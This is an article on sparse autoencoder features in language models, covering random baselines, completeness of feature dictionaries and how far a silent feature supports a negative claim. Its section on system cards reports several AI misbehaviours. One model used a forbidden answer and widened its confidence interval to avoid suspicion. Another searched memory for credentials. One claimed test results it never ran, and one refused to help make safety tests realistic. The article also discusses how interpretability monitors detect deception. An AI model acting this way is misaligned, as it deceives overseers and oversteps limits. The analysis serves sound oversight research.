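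The labels for a random model's features can be correct. Text has a lot of structure before any model processes it, and a random network may preserve enough of it for a feature to respond reliably to one word. Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The share of stable features also collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2 instead of a trained one, although the label scores could still be high.

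Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained models but stopped parts of the autoencoder from learning. They tested three restrictions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, training each autoencoder on 500 million tokens:

- *Frozen decoder:* each feature keeps a random direction.
- *Frozen encoder:* each feature keeps random encoder weights, and training adjusts only its threshold and direction.
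- *Soft-frozen decoder:* each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

For batch top-k autoencoders with 73,728 features on the middle of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
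| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The detection score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris. In the test of labels, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

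Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. In 30 comparisons, the trained version explained significantly more variance every time, detected concepts significantly better in 21 and edited facts significantly better in 20. The soft-frozen version is also not purely random, because training can still move its directions towards learned ones. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Feature 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with "starts with S", and that was enough to affect the model's answer.

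The frozen decoder's detection score of 0.69 is harder to dismiss. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, at least one will track almost any common concept by chance, so finding one that fits "positive review" is weak evidence that the dictionary has captured the model's own concepts.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary is complete either. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k design recovered 43% of the concepts, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

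### The strong feature hypothesis

Even an autoencoder with none of these faults would give a complete vocabulary only if everything the model computes with were a direction with one meaning that people can understand on its own. This is the strong feature hypothesis. A weaker claim, that models represent many concepts as directions, has good experimental support. Perhaps few researchers fully believe the strong version, but a plan to make a model safe by checking all its features depends on it.

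A dictionary of features may not give a fixed vocabulary, partly because the world may not divide naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" covers many breeds, and it isn't obvious whether a model should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds or for both. Some variables may also have no meaning in terms of the text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which would be hard to label from the program's inputs. A feature's role can also change with context. For example, it can mark singular nouns in one computation but look much more specific in its top-activating examples.

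A system can also act on something it doesn't record anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program may choose a move by searching a huge number of positions, without any part of the program containing the reason for the choice. If a language model's tendency to deceive people worked like this, there would be no "deception" feature to find, however good the dictionary was. The chess example shows only that this is possible, and language models have no such search built in. But anyone who assumes domain closure has to rule the possibility out.

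### How far the replies go

A claim about features can be made definite by restricting it to one named dictionary. "Feature 6510 of this autoencoder is inactive on this token" is definite, whatever another autoencoder does. Numbered features satisfy both of Reiter's assumptions, since each number stands for a different feature and the dictionary contains no others. The claim also has to name the encoder because, as Nelson and colleagues showed, the directions alone may not determine which features are active. Results stated this way are repeatable, but they describe only an autoencoder. To say anything about harmful requests, the engineer still needs labels for the features, and these can overlap or leave concepts out.

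The company can avoid much of this by defining "harmful request" with prompts labelled by people instead of with the feature. The feature then only has to detect the concept. If retraining changes the feature, the company can test the new one on the same prompts. The model doesn't even need to have learned the concept, since a feature from a random network would work as a screen if it detected harmful prompts reliably. For screening, this fully solves the problem of non-unique dictionaries. But it covers only concepts that someone thought to label, so it can't provide a list of everything the model represents.

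A third reply is that interventions can show that a direction matters regardless of which dictionary is used. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took a language model's average activations for values such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday" and moved the activations gradually from one average to the other. The model's predictions changed smoothly. The intervention didn't use an autoencoder, so the result can't be a side effect of one.

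But an intervention can't show that a direction is the only correct one. If a model uses a plane, many directions in that plane will affect its output, including pairs of directions that no dictionary contains. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, training also selects which features to change, and it can combine random directions into a useful one. Researchers can guard against this by testing an intervention on new kinds of examples and repeating the procedure on a random model. Passing both checks would still be evidence only that the model uses the direction, not that the dictionary covers all of the model's features.

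### Graded outputs and vague concepts

In Reiter's databases, a statement is either true or false, but a feature's output is a number, and many concepts have no sharp boundary. These are separate problems, because a feature can respond gradually to a sharp concept such as "above 30°C" or be only on or off for a vague one such as "harmful".

Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B represents temperatures, ages, colours and days along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. Autoencoders often cover such a curve with several features that each respond to one part of it, which the paper calls tiling. For example, a feature labelled "warm weather" might respond to temperatures from 15 to 25°C, while another responds to higher temperatures. The "warm weather" feature would then be inactive on a text about a 30°C day, but that doesn't mean the day wasn't warm.

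Many ways of dividing the curve work equally well, which may explain part of the difference between training runs. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, and interpreting them as a group. They warn that this is unreliable, because real features divide the curve untidily and often overlap.

A single threshold also discards information, since weak activation of a feature is usually weaker evidence than strong activation. An engineer can instead measure how often harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in each range. But a stronger activation could mean either that the request is more harmful or that its wording is more typical of harmful requests.

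Better measurement doesn't resolve vagueness. People can know everything about a prompt that asks how to pick a lock and still disagree about whether it is harmful. If a "harmful" feature is inactive on this prompt, the closed-world reading treats the prompt as not harmful. The open-world reading treats its status as unknown, which wrongly suggests that more information would settle the matter.

The feature's sensitivity then depends on which prompts people count as harmful. Suppose they judge 60 prompts clearly harmful and 40 borderline, and the feature is active on 57 of the clear cases and 12 of the borderline ones. Its sensitivity is 95% if only the clear cases count as harmful and 69% if the borderline ones do too. With a false-alarm rate of 1% either way, finding the feature inactive divides the odds that a prompt is harmful by about 20 under the narrow definition and by about 3 under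 the broad one. Further tests of the feature can't settle which figure is right, because that depends on what the company means by "harmful".

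## Claiming that a model does not represent something

An inactive feature is evidence about one prompt, but people also make negative claims about whole models. Suppose a customer asks the company whether its model represents a particular nerve agent. An engineer searches the feature labels, finds no mention of it and wants to answer "no". The search supports only the much weaker claim that none of the labels mentions the agent.

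### Three negative claims

If X is the concept, the engineer could mean any of these:

- *Dictionary claim:* no feature in this dictionary has the label X.
- *Probe claim:* no probe of a stated kind finds X in the model's activations.
- *Model claim:* the model does not represent X.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two methods that lead to different negative claims. Researchers can split a network into components, describe each one, and report that no description mentions a given concept. Or they can start with the concept, look for a component that matches it, and report that they found none.

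The dictionary claim is easy to check, because one autoencoder has a finite list of features. The check only needs a rule for which labels count as X, such as whether "toxic chemicals" counts for a nerve agent. But labels can be wrong, so a more useful claim is that no feature detects X with at least a stated sensitivity and precision. To support this claim, the engineer needs examples with and without X.

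The probe claim should also include the layers and tokens, the kind of probe, the number of training examples and the score. A score at chance level may only reflect a small test. If a probe gets 50 of 100 balanced examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy reaches about 60%, and with 500 of 1,000 it still reaches 53%. The engineer should also run the same procedure, with the same number of examples, on a similar concept that the model clearly represents. If that probe fails too, the procedure is too weak to support a negative claim.

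A model can store information in a form that some probes can't read. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and X is present exactly when they are equal. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe that multiplies the two numbers gets all four right.

For many autoencoders, the claim that no linear probe could detect X at a layer is stronger than the claim that no autoencoder feature there detects it. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so it is itself a linear probe. If no linear probe could detect X, no such feature could either. The reverse doesn't hold. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in reconstructing a particle's direction, ranking a random positive case above a random negative one 92.5%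 of the time, but no single autoencoder feature passed the paper's tests for this property.

The claim that a model does not represent X covers every layer, every token and every form in which the model could store X, so no number of failed searches can prove it. Sometimes one can prove it by showing that the information never reached the model. If someone draws a 20-digit number at random after training and never shows it to the model, the model doesn't represent that number, apart from a negligible chance of coincidence. This argument doesn't work for a nerve agent described in public texts, because the model may have been trained on them.

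If "represents" means that the activations contain information about X, one successful probe is enough to refute the claim that a model does not represent X, provided the probe is too simple to compute X itself. But if "represents" means that the model uses X, a successful probe is not enough to refute the claim.

### How a knowledge base can justify a local "no"

Large public knowledge bases such as Wikidata have the same problem. They are too incomplete for the closed-world reading, but under the open-world reading a query can never return "no". *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys the options in between, which apply the closed-world reading to only parts of a knowledge base.

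They compare the records with an imaginary ideal knowledge base that contains every true statement about the domain. For any kind of statement, such as "Marie Curie advised someone",

recall = recorded statements of that kind / true statements of that kind

Assuming everything on record is true, the records are complete for that kind of statement when recall is 1. The survey's example, a small knowledge base about Curie, illustrates three ways to justify a "no".

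A *completeness statement* is a claim that the records contain every true statement of one kind. If someone vouches that all of Curie's advisees are on record, and Louis de Broglie isn't among them, we can conclude that she did not advise him. We can't conclude anything about awards missing from the records, because the claim covers only her advisees.

The *partial completeness assumption* is a general rule that we can apply without anyone confirming that particular records are complete. If the records give at least one value for a property, we assume that there are no others. If they give none, we assume nothing about that property. This is safe for a birthplace, since a person has only one. But the example lists Curie only as a citizen of Poland, so the rule wrongly implies that she was not a citizen of France.

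A *known count* lets us measure how much is missing. If Curie received 37 awards and two are on record, recall is 2/37, or about 5.4%. If the number on record matches the count, the records are complete and any other claim of that kind is false.

Other signals that the records are complete are weaker. For example, recent editions may have added nothing, or the subject may be famous enough for many people to have checked the entry. In experiments that combined several such signals, predictions of completeness had an F1 of at least 0.9 for nine of ten properties. The exception was predicting whether the records listed all of a person's spouses.

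Applying these methods to features goes beyond the survey. For a single feature, a completeness statement is the coverage claim restricted to a named domain, such as "this feature is active on every harmful request in English in last month's traffic". Nobody entered the feature's records by hand, so vouching for it requires testing it.

The partial completeness assumption is safe only for concepts that exclude each other, such as different first letters. None of the first-letter features activates on "short", so under this assumption we can't conclude anything about its first letter, while under the closed-world reading we would wrongly conclude that it doesn't start with S.

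As with recent editions, if ever larger dictionaries add no new concepts of some kind, the list may be complete. But when Templeton and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features in 2024, they found that coverage grew with size.

All these methods also need a clear definition of what a complete list would contain. Razniewski and colleagues say that such a definition exists for the members of the United Nations but not for hobbies, because it is unclear whether eating chocolate was one of Einstein's. "Harmful request" is closer to hobbies, since it can be unclear whether a request counts as harmful.

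### Estimating what two dictionaries both missed

When nobody knows the true count, researchers can sometimes estimate it from two samples. Biologists use this method, called mark and recapture, to count fish. In the survey's example, a biologist catches seven fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. The next day, 40% of the fish in a new catch have marks. If 40% of all the fish in the pond have marks, the pond holds 7/0.4 = 17.5 fish. The true number in the example is 18.

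Two dictionaries can play the part of the two catches. Suppose one has features for 60 concepts of some kind, such as poisons, the other has features for 50, and 40 concepts are in both. The first dictionary therefore contains 80% of what the second one found. If it also contains 80% of all the poisons that the model represents, there are 60/0.8 of them:

60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together the two dictionaries found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 concepts. The estimated total is about 75, so about five concepts are in neither dictionary. Counting only chance error, the 95% interval for that total is roughly 70 to 81.

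The calculation assumes that a concept missing from the first dictionary is no more likely than any other concept to be missing from the second. Suppose the model also represents 25 poisons that are too rare for either dictionary to learn. The counts of 60, 50 and 40 don't change, so the estimate is still 75, but the true total is 100, and 30 of those poisons are in neither dictionary.

Less extreme differences between concepts also make the estimate too low. If p and q are the chances that each dictionary finds a given concept, then for large samples

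estimate / true total = (average of p) × (average of q) / (average of p × q)

For example, suppose half of the concepts are common, with a 90% chance of being in each dictionary, and half are rare, with a 20% chance. The averages of p and q are both 0.55, and the average of p × q is (0.81 + 0.04)/2 = 0.425. The estimate is about 71% of the true total.

Real dictionaries probably do miss some of the same concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary nearly always had a feature for chemical elements that its training data mentioned often, but not for those it rarely mentioned. Two dictionaries trained on the same text will therefore tend to lack the same rare concepts, whatever their random seeds. *Position* (2025) describes another cause. If a top-k autoencoder allows fewer active features than there are concepts present, it has to merge or ignore some of them, and a second autoencoder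 with the same k has the same limit.

Errors in matching can instead make the estimate too high, so it is not reliable even as a lower bound. Leask and colleagues showed that a larger dictionary may replace a smaller one's concepts with features for narrower combinations. If that hides five of the 40 shared poisons, the overlap falls to 35 and the estimate rises to about 86.

With more than two dictionaries, one can estimate the total number of concepts from how many turn up only once. Suppose several dictionaries together make 200 finds, which cover 80 different concepts, and 20 of these concepts turn up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the total is 80/(1 − 20/200), or about 89. Razniewski and colleagues report that similar estimators, applied to Wikidata edits, approached the true number for five of eight classes. They also warn that one very productive contributor can inflate the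 estimate by adding many items that nobody else adds. A dictionary much larger than the others could do the same.

The survey stresses that both samples must come from the real world, not from the existing records. Drawing features twice from one dictionary would therefore give no information about what that dictionary lacks. A better second sample would come from a method that misses different things, such as asking the model questions.

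### London boroughs and first letters

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared what Claude 3 Sonnet knew about London's boroughs with the features they could find for them. The model could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in a dictionary of 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32 boroughs, so the search found no dedicated feature for about 13. For those boroughs, the claim that the dictionary has no such feature seemed to be true, but the claim that the model does not represent the borough was false.

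They searched for a concept by giving the model a short phrase that named it, taking the five features with the highest outputs on the last token and having the model describe each one. A person then judged whether a description singled out the concept. This method could miss a feature that ranked sixth or had a poor description, so "no feature found" was itself a conclusion drawn from missing evidence. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and other kinds of concept showed a similar pattern.

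For animals, foods, cities and chemical elements, whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often the training text mentioned it. A concept was more likely than not to have a feature if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that are ever active in a large sample). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to be likely to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. An obscure nerve agent would therefore probably lack a feature even if the model knew a lot about it.

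The dictionary may also represent a concept without a dedicated feature. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify together. A search for the label "New York City" would miss both features.

Researchers can close the domain of first letters because they know the first letter of every word and the list of tokens is finite. With a fixed prompt, they could test every word in the vocabulary that starts with S and find every miss, whereas sampling can never establish a sensitivity of 100%. The domain is closed only for that prompt, since the same word can occur in endlessly many contexts.

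A completeness statement about a closed domain can be checked, but it may still be false, as the miss on "short" shows. The list of London boroughs is also complete, so the 60% is meaningful. For harmful requests, neither the full list nor the answer for each prompt is available in advance.

Researchers can also build a closed domain by making artificial activations from known concepts. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 trained autoencoders recovered all 256 concepts. Under a strict matching threshold of 0.95 cosine similarity, the average share recovered was at most 3.6% in any of the ten settings. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports much better results on SynthSAEBench, with an average F1 of 0.95 on the rarest quarter of its concepts. The difference shows that recall depends strongly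 on the data and the training method, so a figure from one domain can't support a claim of completeness in another.

### Features and probes as detectors

A claim that a model does not represent something is only as reliable as the detector used to look for it, and single features have mostly been weaker detectors than probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers that use autoencoder features with logistic regression on 113 yes-or-no tasks, and the features did no better. According to Chanin and colleagues, simple linear probes beat the features on data both similar to and different from the training data, even with very few training examples. They suspect that one of the main causes of the features' weaker performance is hedging, in which a feature mixes in part of a correlated concept.

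*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which tested autoencoder features as concept detectors for images and text, suggests another cause. Shrinkage may reduce the contrast between moderate activations and the strongest ones, which are the most reliable signs of a concept.

Some results favour autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions an earlier experiment on artificial data about bioweapons, in which classifiers built on features sometimes had an advantage when they combined several tokens. In 2025, another group reduced each feature to "on" or "off", pooled the results over tokens, and reported that classifiers using the whole dictionary beat the baselines. Both experiments support training a classifier on many features together, but they don't support the company's reliance on one labelled feature.

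Sparse probing can also give high accuracy when no feature represents the concept, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) warns. In this method, researchers use labelled examples to choose the feature or few features that best predict a concept. The paper compares neurons with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Transcoders did better at detecting particular pairs of neighbouring tokens, but neurons already had an average AUC of 0.988, so it is unclear whether the transcoders had found anything the neurons lacked.

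AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It can be high even when nearly all detections of a rare concept are wrong. If a pair of tokens occurs once in 10,000 positions and the AUC is 0.988, then on average about 120 other positions score higher than the one where the pair occurs.

For the nerve agent, the company should therefore train a probe before saying more than "no feature has this label". If the probe finds the concept, the answer to the customer's question is "yes", in the sense that the activations contain the information. The company can also ask the model about the nerve agent. A correct answer refutes the claim about the model, but a refusal or a wrong answer doesn't establish it, since a model may withhold information it has.

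### Negative findings in system cards

Developers of AI models now report silent features as evidence. A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model that was told not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

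The card reports that when the model wrote the query, "no concerning features were active, suggesting that this was genuinely accidental". The first half is a dictionary claim about one stretch of text. The second half is a claim about the model's intention, and it follows only if a deliberate violation would probably have activated one of those features.

The card doesn't give the probability that a deliberate violation would activate a concerning feature. The result depends on it, as an example shows. Assume the query was equally likely to be a deliberate violation or an accident, and that accidents activate a concerning feature 5% of the time. If deliberate violations do so 80% of the time, finding no active concerning feature lowers the probability of intent from 50% to 17%. If they do so only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 42%.

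There is some evidence that the detector works in this setting. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active in the same transcript once the answer had appeared. The autoencoder therefore has features for such content, and they can activate on this kind of text. But by then the forbidden answer was already in the model's context, and planning to obtain it might activate different features. The autoencoder also covered only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it could have missed a plan represented in another layer.

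Later, when the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features for rationalizing theft were active. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model regarded the explanation as a somewhat insincere excuse. But those features could relate to the model's use of the answer rather than to its query, so the query could still plausibly have been an accident. The surrounding text supports this better than the inactive features do, because it shows that the model was working on something else when it made the query.

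A more exact report would name the features, the threshold and the tokens, and add how often the same features were active in known cases of deliberate rule-breaking. The same card is more careful when it discusses a model that had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. It says that neither features nor verbal descriptions of activations "provide clear evidence" that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, which leaves open whether it knew.

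The threshold matters most in the card's large-scale monitoring of training. Anthropic recorded each chosen feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value would rank in the top 1% of a reference set. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception and that the reference set is similar. The rule would flag about 100 transcripts, so even a perfect deception feature would catch only about a third of the deceptive ones. That is fine for finding examples to review, which was Anthropic's purpose, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a transcript contains no deception.

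Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 words a similar finding more precisely, naming the concepts, the parts of the transcript and an exception. The model had refused to help make safety tests more realistic, giving the odd reason that this would undermine safety testing. Researchers wondered whether this reason was a cover story. They report no concerning activations related to "concealment, deception, or false excuses" in those parts of the transcript, apart from features already active on the user's prompt.

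The exception for features already active on the prompt is reasonable, because the prompt itself was about deceiving a model. Features for deception were active there, so their later activity would not have shown that the model was lying. But the exception also removes some of the features that would be most useful. The finding therefore depends on relevant features that were inactive on the prompt, and the card doesn't report how many there were or how well they detect false excuses.

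By September 2026 the method had changed. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator read transcripts together with plain-language descriptions of the model's activations. In one case, the model reported test results, but the descriptions indicated that it had never run the test. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and behavioural monitoring had already flagged them. They can show that a problem exists, but not how rare it is or that some other problem is absent.

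The same card contains a negative finding with a clear domain, though it concerns behaviour rather than internal features. Researchers drew 500 random transcripts from tests of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons and had a model grade them for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). None scored above 1 out of 10. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.6% of such transcripts would score higher (3/500). This limit covers only sandbagging that the grader can recognise.

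### A form for stating the claim

A claim about a feature becomes testable when it states five things: which way the implication runs, the domain, the threshold, how to read silence, and what would make its authors withdraw it. The "starts with S" feature in Gemma-2-2B is a convenient case because the right answers are known. Its F1 of 0.81 doesn't fix its sensitivity, but it does set a lower limit. Precision can't exceed 1, so sensitivity must be at least 0.81/(2 − 0.81), or 0.68, and the same limit applies to precision. If researchers calculated the F1 with any output above zero counted as active, the form reads:

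| Part of the claim | Feature 6510 |
|---|---|
| Direction | If the feature is active, the word probably starts with S (precision at least 0.68). Words that start with S don't always activate it. |
| Domain | Single words like those in the original test, read at the word itself, in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with one named autoencoder of about 16,000 features |
| Threshold | Any output above zero |
| Reading of silence | Evidence against S but not proof. No conclusion if feature 1085, which responds to "short", is active. |
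| Withdrawal | 58 or fewer activations on 100 new words that start with S, or a precision clearly below 0.68 on new words |

The lowest sensitivity consistent with the F1 score is 0.68. At that sensitivity, the feature misses 32% of S-words, so when it doesn't activate, the odds of S fall to about a third of what they were. The number in the last row comes from the same limit. If the true sensitivity were 0.68, the chance of 58 or fewer activations on 100 independent S-words would be about 2%.

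If feature 6510 and every other letter feature are inactive on a word, the engineer can say that this autoencoder's features did not indicate the word's first letter at layer 3. Naming the autoencoder and the layer limits the claim to them, rather than the whole model. To say that the model doesn't represent the letter, the engineer would at least need a probe that fails on this word but works on similar ones. The probe succeeded on "short", so the engineer can't make that claim about that word.
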